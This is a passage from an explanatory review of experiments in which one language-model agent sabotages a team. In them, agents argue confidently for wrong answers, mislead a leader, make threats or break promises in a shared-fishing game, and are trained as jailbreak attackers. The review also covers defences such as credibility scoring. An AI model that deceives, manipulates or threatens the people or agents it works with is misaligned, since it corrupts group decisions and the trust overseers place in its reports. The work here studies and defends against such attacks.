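In a group discussion, every member works on the whole problem and then has a say in the answer. As in the five-way vote described earlier, losing one member does little harm, so a saboteur has to do most of its damage by changing other members' minds. Experimental results differ on how easy that is. A saboteur barely affected the group in some experiments, but in others a single member with a plausible argument often led honest members to abandon correct answers.

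### Ranking survival gear with a saboteur

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave language models two exercises that psychologists have long used with human groups. Both ask a team to rank 15 items by their importance for survival, one after a crash-landing on the Moon and the other after a yacht fire at sea. A team's error is the sum of how many places each item is from its position in an expert list. A perfect list scores 0, and a reversed one scores 112.

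The standard team was four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. No member had a special role, and each exercise had four steps:

1. Each model ranks the items alone.
2. The models state their rankings in random order.
3. They discuss the problem for four rounds, and every model speaks in each round.
4. Each model gives a final answer, and the majority decides. If there is a tie, the team picks at random.

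In the sabotage test, one member received the worst possible ranking and was told to make the team do badly. The others received no extra information. Pappu and colleagues report "minimal performance degradation" in both exercises, for several team sizes and all three mixes of models.

They present these results only as charts, with three runs per condition. In their main experiment on the Moon exercise, the error varied by about 8 points from run to run. If it varied as much here, an average of three runs would be uncertain by almost 5 points, so any single comparison could miss a moderate loss. The small loss across so many conditions is more convincing than any one comparison.

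The experiment doesn't include a team with a member missing. But if the total drop in performance is small and losing a member doesn't improve the team, the saboteur must add little harm beyond the loss of that member.

The voting rule also suggests that the honest members usually came to agree. If all four final lists differed, the team would pick one at random and get the saboteur's a quarter of the time. If the honest lists scored 35 (an invented figure) and the saboteur's scored 112, the average error would rise to about 54, which is not a small loss. So either the honest members settled on a common list, or the saboteur abandoned its own.

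### How compromise dilutes an opinion

Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise protected the teams. Averaging the members' rankings shows how it could. Suppose the honest members all rank an item 5th and the saboteur ranks it 15th. The mean rank is (3 × 5 + 15)/4 = 7.5 in a team of four and (9 × 5 + 15)/10 = 6 in a team of ten, so the saboteur shifts the result less in the larger team.

Averaging weakens good opinions in the same way. If an expert correctly ranks the item 1st and everyone else ranks it 5th, the mean is 4 in a team of four and 4.6 in a team of ten, so the expert moves the team by at most one place. This is only an illustration, because the teams in the study voted instead of averaging their lists.

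Averaging protects a complete ranking even better than it protects a single item. If three honest members have the exact expert list and the saboteur has its reverse, the mean positions run from 4.5 to 11.5 instead of from 1 to 15, but the items stay in the right order, so the error is zero. The saboteur can then do harm only by magnifying the honest members' mistakes. In a team of four, those mistakes count 1.5 times as much relative to the true order as they would without the saboteur, and in a team of ten they count 1.125 times as much.

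Experiments with an expert instead of a saboteur provide the evidence that language models do compromise. In the Moon exercise, a model that knew the experts' reasoning had an average error of about 15 on its own. A team with one such expert had an error of 25, even when the researchers told the others who the expert was. A team of four experts had an error of 16, so discussion by itself did little damage.

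In one conversation, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that the crew was on the sunlit side and that spacesuits control temperature. A teammate acknowledged the argument and proposed 8th place as a compromise. The more often non-experts made such proposals, the further the team fell short of its expert (a correlation of 0.55 in the Moon exercise).

The paper reports that teams fell up to 41.1% short of their best member. That figure comes from a team of newer models, including GPT-5, that answered 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The team scored 28%. Pappu and colleagues compare this with 47.5%, the score the team could have reached by following a member with the right answer whenever there was one. The "best member" therefore changes from question to question. GPT-5, the best single model, scored 29%, one point more than the team.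 The survival exercises are better evidence of dilution because the same member is the expert throughout.

Pappu and colleagues analysed conversations only from teams with an expert, so their analysis doesn't establish that compromise also stopped the saboteur. The honest members may instead have recognized the reversed list as absurd, since NASA's list puts oxygen first and a box of matches last.

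The sabotage test used only the worst possible ranking. A milder lie could separate the two explanations. If members average their rankings, a saboteur in a team of four that ranks the 5th item 8th instead of 15th shifts the item's average position by 0.75 places instead of 2.5, and does less harm. If members reject whatever looks absurd, the milder lie may do more harm because they are less likely to notice it.

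### Arguing for a plausible wrong answer

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, gave the saboteur a more believable claim. Three models solved a mathematics or science problem separately, read one another's answers, and revised their own over five rounds. For each problem, the researchers changed the correct answer into a plausible wrong one. They told the saboteur to commit to it, argue for it briefly and express no doubt.

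They scored only the honest members, so the saboteur's own wrong answer doesn't count. Their main measure of lost answers is the flip rate. Of the problems that every honest member got right at first, it is the share on which at least one of them was wrong by the end.

| Honest model and problems | No saboteur | One saboteur | One saboteur, one different honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
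| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, university-level science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In each group, the saboteur was a copy of the same model as the honest agents, so its success didn't depend on greater ability. It more than doubled the flip rate of the Llama group. The GPT-4.1 group hardly changed on the mathematics problems but lost many more correct answers on the science problems.

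Some flips happen without a saboteur, so only the increase when one is present shows how readily members believe it. The table understates that increase because a group with a saboteur has only two honest members who could flip, while a group without one has three. If members flipped independently, each Llama model's chance of flipping would have risen from about 5% to 17%. On the mathematics problems, each GPT-4.1 model's chance would have risen from about 3% to 5%.

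An average can also stay the same because two opposite effects cancel out. Nilayam and colleagues found that the saboteur in the GPT-4.1 mathematics group kept some honest members from correcting their mistakes but kept others from changing correct answers to wrong ones, so the number of correct final answers did not change.

In a related test, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, replaced the third Llama model in the group. Honest members ended with 71% of answers right when gpt-oss-120b was honest and 22% when it was the saboteur. With the third Llama model, they ended with 42%. Losing the third Llama's help can explain little of the fall from 42% to 22%, because only 1.3% of all answers in the all-Llama group changed from wrong to right in the first round of revision. Most of the fall is therefore probably due to the honest members' credulity.

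The last column of the table suggests a defence, which is to replace one of the two honest members with an honest gpt-oss-120b. Nilayam and colleagues attribute the benefit to mixing different kinds of model. However, gpt-oss-120b also seems much better at these problems than Llama-3.1-70B, and its own answers count in the new flip rate. A fair test of diversity would use a different model of equal ability.

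Other experiments also found large losses. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), one persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of the other models by up to 30%. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. The attacks and results are so similar that it is safer to treat the two papers as one piece of evidence.

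In both papers, adding members or rounds did not reliably help. This makes sense if the saboteur is convincing the other members, because an argument that convinces one copy of a model will probably convince the others. The result is hard to reconcile with averaging, which would reduce a saboteur's influence as the group grew.

Results differ on how much a better argument helps the saboteur. Kraidia and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger when the saboteur could choose the best of several drafts or look up supporting documents. Nilayam and colleagues tried four versions of their saboteur, of varying sophistication, and found no consistent difference.

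### A wrong decision or none at all

A saboteur can also succeed without convincing anyone, by keeping the group from reaching a decision. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) counted both outcomes in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*. In their basic set-up, a leader has to calculate the pressure lost by water flowing slowly through a pipe, and its only adviser tries to mislead it. Both agents are GPT-4o mini.

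The calculation needs a friction factor. For slow, smooth flow, the factor is 64/Re, where Re is the Reynolds number, a measure of the type of flow. The adviser insists on 25/Re, which gives a pressure loss of 0.125 pascals instead of 0.32. The leader has up to five exchanges with the adviser and must review its decision before finalizing it.

The leader adopted the false answer in 13 of 30 trials, rejected it in 14 and reached no decision in 3. Two of the 14 rejections still ended in a wrong answer, so the leader was right in only 12 trials, or 40%. Another version of the adviser made up its own error instead of promoting a fixed one. According to Wiesmeier and colleagues, about 67% of those discussions ended without a decision. Counting only wrong decisions would make this adviser look fairly harmless.

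The leader did this badly even though its instructions told it to beware of misleading advice. Changing those instructions had a large effect:

- With no warning, the adviser misled the leader in all 30 trials.
- When the instructions said that the adviser had been wrong in the past, it misled the leader in 20% of trials.
- When the instructions no longer asked for concise replies, the leader rejected the false answer in up to 87% of trials.

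But when all the advisers were honest, a warned leader often kept looking for a misleading one and ran out of time. Groups with more advisers also more often failed to reach a decision, whether or not the advisers were honest.

The researchers suspect that a leader with room for a longer reply solves the problem before it hears the adviser. Their two sample conversations fit this explanation. In one, the leader had already calculated 0.32 pascals when the adviser spoke, and it kept that answer. In the other, the leader had only outlined a method. It then calculated the Reynolds number to check that the adviser's formula applied, correctly concluded that the flow was smooth, and used the formula without checking whether it was right.

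The order of speakers also mattered, perhaps for the same reason. With one honest and one misleading adviser, the leader was never misled when the honest one spoke first, but was misled in 30% of trials when the misleading one did (the paper gives 46.7% for the same order in another comparison).

### Why some saboteurs fail

A group resists a false claim more easily if the claim looks wrong. Wiesmeier and colleagues tested this with a problem about a beam fixed at one end and carrying a weight at the other. The adviser misled the leader in fewer than 10% of trials when it used the formula for a square or triangular beam instead of a rectangular one, and significantly more often when it used the right shape but the wrong bending axis. This supports the idea that the Moon teams rejected an absurd list, and is the opposite of what averaging predicts.

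Making an error subtle can also limit the damage it does. In a division problem, the adviser claimed that 8/13 is 0.614, when it is about 0.615. The leader accepted this in half the trials, but an error that small would matter to few engineers. The friction factor error is more worrying because it looked reasonable but made the result 61% too low.

A plausible false claim often fails to persuade honest members who already know the answer. Osimi and Khoriaty gave groups of GPT-4o-mini models multiple-choice science questions from school tests and told saboteurs to argue convincingly for wrong answers. One model on its own scored 90%, so the honest members already knew most of the answers. Two honest models scored 92%. Accuracy fell by at most 6 percentage points when the honest members outnumbered the saboteurs.

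Claims are harder to reject when there is nothing to check them against. In an experiment from *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), a judge model reads one true and one false answer to a factual question, and neither side can reply. The true answer is calm, while the false one is confident and emotional. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), summarizing the result, reports that the judge often chose the false answer and was highly confident in that choice.

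Confidence can also sway a group that has no saboteur. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three honest models discussed photographs of plants. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning for 324 changes of verdict. Qwen-VL persuaded Grok only 10 times. A saboteur that never gives way may benefit from the same tendency to defer to a confident model.

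More capable models seem to resist a saboteur better. When Wiesmeier and colleagues used GPT-4o or o3-mini as the leader in the pipe problem, the leader never accepted the adviser's answer, though GPT-4o still gave the correct answer in only 62% of trials. The paper describes this as a change to the leader's model, which suggests that a stronger leader faced the same weak adviser. Larger models were also better saboteurs in the software teams of the previous section, so a fair test would upgrade both the leader and the adviser.

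How a group decides also matters. The leader in the engineering study decides alone, so a saboteur needs to convince only one model. In a majority vote among five, the saboteur has its own vote and needs to convince two of the four honest members. Suppose the honest members all start with the right answer and each has a 10% chance of being convinced, independently of the others. The saboteur then has a 5% chance of winning the vote. If each member's chance of being convinced is 43%, as it was for the warned leader, the saboteur's chance of winning rises to 58%, which is higher than against a leader alone. Voting therefore protects a group whose members are hard to convince, but it can help the saboteur when they are easy to convince.

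Copies of one model don't decide independently, which makes the vote even less useful. In the extreme case, they all accept or all reject any given argument, so a group of five is misled as often as a single member.

### Scoring each member's credibility

A group could protect itself by giving less weight to members that have been wrong before. Language models may not do this by themselves, since the small models in *Epistemic Context Learning* largely ignored their peers' track records. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, describe a system that keeps such a record outside the agents. Each agent starts with a score of, for example, 0.5. After each question, a judge model grades the group's answer and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The system then updates every score:

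new score = old score × (1 + η · c · r)

Here r is the grade, from −1 to 1, c is the agent's contribution, and η sets how quickly scores change. As an invented example, suppose η is 0.5, two agents each have a score of 0.5, and the group gives a completely wrong answer (r = −1). A saboteur with a contribution of 0.6 would drop to a score of 0.35, while an honest agent with a contribution of 0.1 would drop to 0.475. On the next question, a coordinator model combines the agents' answers, taking their scores into account. The agents never see the scores, so they can't try to manipulate them.

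Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the system on groups of five small models, three of which were saboteurs. The scores raised a Qwen2.5 group's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65% to 75.5%. A Llama 3.2 group whose members passed messages along a chain improved from 23% to 43%, but a Mistral group's result on research questions fell by 7 points.

Surprisingly, an ordinary majority vote did better than credibility scores on GSM8K even though saboteurs were in the majority. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that some saboteurs switched to the correct answer during the discussion, either because honest agents had persuaded them or to hide their role. Saboteurs that switch so readily are an easy test of a defence, and those in the Moon exercise might be too.

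The system's main weakness is the judge. The experiments used GPT-4o mini, which is more capable than the agents it judged. With the small Llama model as judge instead, the Qwen group's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. A poor judge can credit a saboteur's work to an honest agent or approve a wrong answer, and the scores then reward the wrong members. Even GPT-4o mini judged code unreliably. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a better model is available to judge, it may be simpler to give that model the task directly.

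The scores also depend on past behaviour. A saboteur could answer honestly until its score matched its teammates' scores, and then lie on a question that mattered. The saboteurs in these tests had instructions to mislead from the start, and the researchers note that more sophisticated ones might escape detection.

Even accurate credibility scores can't prevent honest agents from being misled, because the coordinator applies the scores after the agents have talked. On a sample of 50 programming problems, an honest Llama agent solved 32% before the discussion and 16% after it. The coordinator, using the scores, did no better than 16%. Once the honest agents have given up a correct answer, the coordinator may have no correct answer left to choose. Saving each agent's answer from before the discussion would at least preserve the correct one, and would show which agents had changed their answers.

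## One uncooperative member sharing a common resource

A saboteur in a discussion can do harm only through its arguments and its vote, but a member of a group that shares a resource, such as the fish in a lake, can also do harm by taking too much, even if nobody listens to it. Sharing a resource is therefore closer than discussion to the games used in reinforcement learning. For example, *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes five agents that gather apples from trees that die when overpicked, and one of the five ignores the limit. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a similar problem.

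### The lake and the six ways to spoil it

They used GovSim, a game that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had designed to test whether language models can manage a shared resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the game carries out all the catches at once. It then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss the results freely. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons:

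next stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. Otherwise the game ends after 12 months. The stock holds steady as long as the group takes no more than half of it, so four agents with a full lake can take 12.5 tons each. Two other versions replace the fish with grass for sheep or clean water in a river, but the arithmetic is the same.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues made one agent in each group of four uncooperative, in one of six ways:

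- Greedy exploitation: it takes more than its share.
- Strategic deception: it promises restraint and plans to break the promise.
- Threat: it demands a large catch and threatens to empty the lake if anyone objects.
- Punishment: it harms members who break its rules, even at a cost to itself.
- First-mover advantage: it takes a lot early, leaving the others to accept what remains.
- Panic buying: it overfishes because it fears that others will do so first.

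Before each game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five candidate plans for the chosen behaviour, each with a message and a catch for every month. It discarded plans that broke the rules and scored the rest from 0 to 1 on fit with the behaviour, expected payoff, difficulty of detection and persuasiveness. The plan with the highest average score became the deviant's instructions. After each month, the same model edited the remaining steps in response to what had happened, changing as little as possible.

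This deviant is better prepared than the prompted saboteurs in the software teams, but it is not a trained adversary, because Claude scored the plans without trying any of them against the group. The scores also look unreliable, since the best greedy plan got full marks for being hard to detect even though it takes 25 tons a month and announces this from the start. However, human readers recognized the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 sample conversations, so the deviants generally acted as planned.

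### How long the groups lasted

The table gives the average number of months the stock survived and the share of catches that exceeded the sustainable level. The figures for groups with a deviant are averages over the six behaviours.

| Model | Months, all cooperative | Months, one deviant | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one deviant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17.4% |
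| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34.0% | 76.7% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24.4% | 31.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43.0% | 80.0% |

The paper's abstract contrasts the collapse with the "perfect system stability" of cooperative groups, but only the two GPT models achieved that stability. The Mistral-7B groups emptied the lake in the first month even without a deviant. The paper also combines its measures into a "system health" score, which is unreliable because the reported values don't match the published formula. For GPT-5-mini with a deviant, the formula gives at least 46, but the paper reports 23.2.

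Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared the six behaviours using GPT-4.1-mini. First-mover and greedy agents caused the fastest collapse and the most overuse, followed by threatening and panic-buying agents. Groups with a deceptive agent lasted longer than any of these. Groups with a punisher lasted longest, because a punisher cooperates until another member breaks its rule.

The damage seems to depend on how much the deviant takes and how soon. If persuasion were the main source of harm, deception should have been among the worst behaviours, since it relies most on being believed. A deceptive agent may have done less harm because it had to fish modestly at first to appear cooperative.

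### A collapse with nobody deceived

A member can deviate without saying much. In an invented example that uses the game's rules, three members agree on 10 tons each and keep to it, while the fourth takes 25 tons a month, as in the greedy plan.

| Month | Stock at start | Three loyal members | Deviant | Left over | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 25 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 25 | 35 | 70 |
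| 3 | 70 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | about 22 | about 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first month, the agents try to catch only 5 tons more than the sustainable catch, but this excess doubles every month, to 10, 20 and then 40 tons. In the fourth month, they try to catch 55 tons when only 30 are left, so the game divides the 30 tons among them at random and the lake is empty.

All of this is direct damage, because the loyal members believed nothing false and didn't change their behaviour. Losing a member's contribution could explain most of the StarCraft defeat, but it explains none of the loss here, because a fisher adds no fish to the lake. Without the deviant, the other three could take 10 tons each forever.

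In this example, the average agent catches just under 49 tons before the collapse, compared with 47.7 tons in the experiments with GPT-4.1-mini. The match is partly luck, since the experimental figure covers six behaviours, but it means a loss this large could occur without anyone being deceived.

The three loyal members could have saved the lake by cutting their own catches. When they learn of the first 25-ton catch, the stock is 90 tons. If they cut from 10 tons each to 6, the group takes 43 tons and the stock grows to 94. If they wait another month, they have to cut to 3 tons each. In the fourth month it is too late, because the deviant takes more than half of what is left. Smaller catches also can't save the lake from a deviant that takes more than 50 tons when it is full.

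The collapse in the example is therefore also a failure to compensate, since the loyal members kept to a quota that no longer fitted the stock. This isn't credulity as defined here, because they didn't change their actions for the worse.

### Did the others cut back or join in?

Kulshreshtha and colleagues don't report the loyal members' catches separately, but we can use the overuse figures to calculate the minimum share that were too large. The deviant makes one catch in four, so it can account for at most 25% overuse, and anything above that must come from the others. With GPT-4.1-mini, at least an eighth of the loyal members' catches were too large. With Llama-3.1-405B, at least half were, although cooperative groups of that model overfished in only 8.3% of their catches.

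This could happen without imitation. If the sustainable level for each member is an equal share of the regrowth, it falls as the stock shrinks. In the invented example, a catch of 10 tons is within the limit for the first two months and above it for the next two. With no imitation, 10 of 16 catches, or 62.5%, then count as overuse, which is almost exactly the figure for Llama-3.1-405B.

The GPT-5-mini groups had much lower overuse and lasted longer than the group in the example. Their loyal members may have cut their catches as the stock fell, though some deviants may have taken less than 25 tons. But Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe survival times as near zero in the groups with greedy and first-mover agents. A deviant that takes 25 tons can't empty the lake in a month or two if the others take 10 each, so either it took far more than 25 tons or the others began to race it for the remaining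 fish.

Giving in to a threat could protect the lake. The threatening agent is instructed to demand 25 tons a month, which a full lake can support if the other three accept 8 tons each. If they had believed the threat and given in from the start, the stock would have survived. Its collapse therefore suggests that they deferred too little rather than too much, or that the threatening agent carried out its threat after they objected.

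Piatti and colleagues looked more directly at how a group responds. They let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months and then added a newcomer who wanted only to make money and didn't care if the fish ran out. The stock survived all 12 months in 5 of 15 games, compared with 8 of 15 in ordinary groups of five. Average survival fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. A difference of three games could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers told the original four agents, but not the ordinary groups, that they cared about their village.

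In one game that went well, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and the others persuaded it to take less. Agents generally showed concern about overfishing, while the one responsible tended to avoid the subject. So GPT-4o agents noticed an overfisher, and sometimes they influenced it rather than being influenced by it.

That remedy was harder to use against the deviants in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' experiment. The researchers added the monthly editing step because other agents' interventions could pull a deviant away from its plan. The difference between the two experiments may therefore lie as much in how firmly the deviant held to its goal as in how well the others responded.

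### The same catches without the words

No experiment here separates the effects of a deviant's catches from those of its messages, though this would be easy to do. Researchers could run one control without a language model, by taking the deviant's recorded catches and calculating the loss if the other three had always taken 10 tons, as in the example. That loss is the direct damage. If the real group did worse, the other members' responses added to the harm, and if it did better, they compensated for some of it.

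A worse result would still not show why the other agents overfished, since they may have been following the deviant's example or responding to its messages. Separating these causes requires a second run in which the deviant takes the same amounts but sends only neutral messages. The other members should keep talking among themselves, because discussion helps the group even without a deviant. Piatti and colleagues found that agents overused the resource by 22% more when nobody could communicate.

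The second control would be particularly useful for the deceptive agent. In the standard game, everyone sees last month's catches, so a member can lie only about its intentions. If the neutral version did as much harm as the deceptive one, the promises would have made no difference to the amount of harm.

### When the group can impose a penalty

These groups could respond only by talking and cutting back, since the basic game has no binding penalties. *Restitution Over Deterrence* tests the effect of adding them. In its fishing game, one greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three months despite social pressure. When a majority vote could return the outsider's catch to the lake at once, groups did 2.7 to 4.3 times better, across four model families and eight runs per condition. Returning the catch later or expelling the outsider worked less well.

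The doubling rule suggests why speed matters. If a deviant takes 60 tons from a full lake and the other three take 10 each, the remaining 10 tons grow to 20. Expelling the deviant then leaves the others with 20 tons, less than one month's normal catch. Putting the 60 tons back before the fish reproduce gives the group 70 tons, which grow to the full 100, while putting them back afterwards gives it only 80.

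Two recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. This again suggests that some language models can influence an uncooperative member, but the formal penalty worked without requiring the outsider to listen.

A group still has to vote for the penalty. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents write laws for the lake as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. Agents often proposed laws that would expel a named member, but these passed only 1.6% of the time, compared with 35.4% for laws that capped catches.

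Rehm's groups had no planted deviant. They were often deciding whether to expel an ordinary member because the lake could not feed everyone, so their reluctance was arguably a virtue. They might be more willing to expel a member who had been stealing fish. But the form of the proposal also affected the votes. When Rehm put one expulsion law to repeated votes, it passed 8% of the time if the ballot named a member who would have to leave at once, and 55% if the removal would happen only in a later month and the ballot showed no effects on anyone.

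*Internal vs. External* (2026) found a similar reluctance in a game where players contribute to a common fund. Language models that discussed their own rules avoided making members punish one another. One group set a minimum contribution and declared that shortfalls would be corrected automatically, although the game had no way to do this. An outside search program that improved rules by trial and error instead produced an instruction for players to spend one of their own tokens to punish anyone who had contributed too little.

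Delaying an expulsion is harmful when the stock is shrinking. In Rehm's games, all 7 groups that first expelled someone by round three lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with 1 of the 6 that waited until round seven or later. Rehm cautions that groups that could agree so early may have been healthier to begin with.

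## Language-model teams that are trained together

The agents in the fishing games, like nearly all the language models discussed so far, had never trained as a team. The prediction that such groups have no private conventions depends on this, and it is becoming less safe to assume. Zhang's survey lists 32 methods that use reinforcement learning to improve a language-model team or part of one, and nearly all of them appeared within 18 months. They differ in what the training changes:

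- Who communicates with whom. The language models stay as they are, and a small separate network learns which of them should exchange messages.
- The orchestrator's decisions. An orchestrator is a lead agent that hands out tasks and combines the results. Training changes the orchestrator but not the agents under it.
- The agents' weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. Several agents learn at once, so each can adapt to the others.

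Zhang groups the first two approaches as training with frozen sub-agents and calls this the most common approach in practice, because it takes little compute and is stable. He doesn't give a count, and his list of papers suggests that researchers often try to improve the sub-agents too. Of the language-model papers, 14 assign reward or credit to individual agents, 10 to roles such as planner or checker, and 8 to the orchestrator. We can't infer from these counts how common each approach is in the field, because the labels don't match the three approaches exactly and he chose the papers for their relevance.

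Companies disclose little about training language-model agents together. Moonshot AI reports that it trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system to start and direct up to 100 sub-agents, at first with the sub-agents frozen. OpenAI and Anthropic describe products in which many agents work in parallel, but according to Zhang, they don't say whether they train the agents to coordinate.

A private code needs a sender and a receiver that both adapt, so it is unlikely to arise while the sub-agents are frozen. Training only the orchestrator can still make a team more fragile. Zhang describes orchestrators that learn to send nearly all the work to one sub-agent because it is slightly better than the rest. A fault in a randomly chosen sub-agent would still affect the same share of the work on average, but an attacker who could choose which sub-agent to hijack could affect almost all of it.

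The survey found little adversarial testing. The only benchmark it lists as testing robustness systematically is TAMAS, whose teams of specialists had not trained together. The survey found no published defence against false messages from a teammate, and no training method that protects an orchestrator from a misleading report. Slightly more work exists than the survey reports. Its coverage chart marks Agent Q-Mix as having no bearing on safety, although that paper includes a test with an adversary, and the survey omits AdvEvo-MARL, which trains a team against attackers.

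### Learning whom to talk to

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, used QMIX, the algorithm behind the StarCraft team, for a much narrower set of decisions. In each round of a discussion, every agent chooses one of six actions:

- work alone
- send its message to everyone
- send its message to one other agent
- collect messages from everyone
- pass its work to the next agent for checking
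- exchange messages with one partner.

Together, these choices determine who receives whose messages. The language models then write their messages in ordinary language. After two or three rounds, another model reads all the answers and gives the team's answer.

The researchers trained only the small network that makes the choices. They used 15 practice problems for each of three subject areas, and training took 30 to 60 minutes per area on one ordinary processor. For teams built on gpt-oss-120b, the reward was

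R = 1.25 × accuracy − 0.10 × min(tokens used / 10,000, 1)

Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes. A correct answer that takes 2,000 tokens earns a reward of 1.23, while one that takes 10,000 earns 1.15. The network therefore learns mainly to get the answer right and secondarily to send fewer messages.

To test robustness, Jiang and colleagues replaced one of three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They compared Agent Q-Mix with LLM-Debate, in which models argue over several rounds; GPTSwarm, which also learns how to connect agents; and the AutoGen framework. Accuracy fell by 2.86 percentage points with Agent Q-Mix, 8.57 with LLM-Debate, and 10 with both GPTSwarm and AutoGen.

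The test had only 70 questions, so these percentages stand for small numbers of answers:

| System | Correct, all honest | Correct, one adversary | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Q-Mix | 65 (92.86%) | 63 (90.00%) | 2 |
| LLM-Debate | 55 (78.57%) | 49 (70.00%) | 6 |
| GPTSwarm | 57 (81.43%) | 50 (71.43%) | 7 |
| AutoGen | 57 (81.43%) | 50 (71.43%) | 7 |

If the number of lost questions varies by chance like a count of rare events, the four-question difference between losing two and losing six has a standard error of √(2 + 6), or about 2.8 questions. The difference from the other two systems is five, with a standard error of 3, which is only slightly stronger evidence. The results all favor Agent Q-Mix, but the test is too small to establish that it is more robust.

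The total scores are more informative. A single gpt-oss-120b model answered 52 questions correctly. With an adversary, the other three systems scored slightly below that, while Agent Q-Mix still scored well above it. The paper doesn't report a score for a team of two on this test. But if removing a member doesn't improve the team, the adversary lowered the score by at most two questions more than removing a member would have.

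### Did the team isolate the adversary?

Jiang and colleagues attribute the small loss to the trained network cutting off the adversary. They report that the adversary had significantly fewer outgoing connections than an honest agent in the same place and that the other two agents communicated more with each other, but they don't give figures for either change.

This explanation has some gaps. The training as described doesn't include an adversary, so the network would have had to learn from honest discussions how to treat a dishonest agent. Cutting connections also can't keep the wrong answer out of the final decision, because the last model reads all three agents' answers regardless of how the agents are connected.

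The paper also doesn't specify whether the trained network still chose the adversary's actions, which largely determine an agent's outgoing connections. If it did, the system could silence the adversary because the adversary had never controlled its own communication. A fully hijacked agent could send its message to everyone in every round.

A simpler explanation is that the agents communicated little. On these questions, the network mostly connected an agent with just one other. The team used about 1,600 tokens per question, while the other multi-agent systems used at least four times as many. An adversary has fewer chances to mislead a team whose members seldom read each other's messages. If this is the reason, the protection came from the penalty for using tokens and would be weaker where the network has agents communicate more. On hard mathematics problems, it mostly had agents send messages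 to everyone, but Jiang and colleagues report no test with an adversary on those problems.

### Why the StarCraft team collapsed and this one didn't

Both teams used QMIX, but a deviant member made the StarCraft team lose nearly every game and the Agent Q-Mix team miss two more questions out of 70. One reason is that QMIX learned everything the StarCraft units did, from moving to choosing targets, while in Agent Q-Mix it learned only who should talk to whom. The language model in Agent Q-Mix could already answer questions. Even if the learned communication pattern failed completely, each honest agent could still answer about three-quarters of the questions.

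The language-model task also gives the team a backup that the StarCraft team lacked. Two honest agents can each produce a complete answer, and the final model needs only one correct answer to choose from.

The adversaries also differed, because Lin and colleagues trained theirs against a fixed team, while the one in Agent Q-Mix only gave wrong answers. This difference probably matters less than redundancy, because even a Stalker acting at random was enough to defeat the StarCraft team.

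The two results are therefore compatible, and the newer one provides little evidence about how well cooperation learned with QMIX withstands an attack. A closer equivalent of the StarCraft experiment would train an adversary to control both an agent's messages and its choice of recipients, while keeping the rest of the team fixed.

### Training a team against its attackers

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, changed the language models themselves. Their method trains a group of attackers, which try to make a team produce harmful content, together with the team's members, called defenders. Each agent has its own model instead of sharing one set of weights. The procedure has four steps:

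1. Collect 1,000 harmful requests and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Use about 4,000 of the resulting examples to teach the attackers how such prompts work.
2. Let the attackers rewrite the prompts while the defenders respond to them and also solve mathematics problems.
3. Score the responses for safety and correctness. Attackers earn reward when the team's final output is harmful. Defenders earn it for safe and correct work, judged on both their own responses and the final output.
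4. Update all the models and repeat, so that the attackers keep looking for new weaknesses and the defenders keep adapting.

Safety and correctness each score +1 or −1. Safety has a weight of 1 and correctness a weight of 0.5 in the first half of training, and the weights are reversed in the second half. If both scores are added for the same response, a correct but harmful response earns −0.5 in the first half and +0.5 in the second, when it scores higher than a safe but wrong one. Reversing the weights should help defenders keep their ability to solve problems, but it could also undo some of what they learned about safety.

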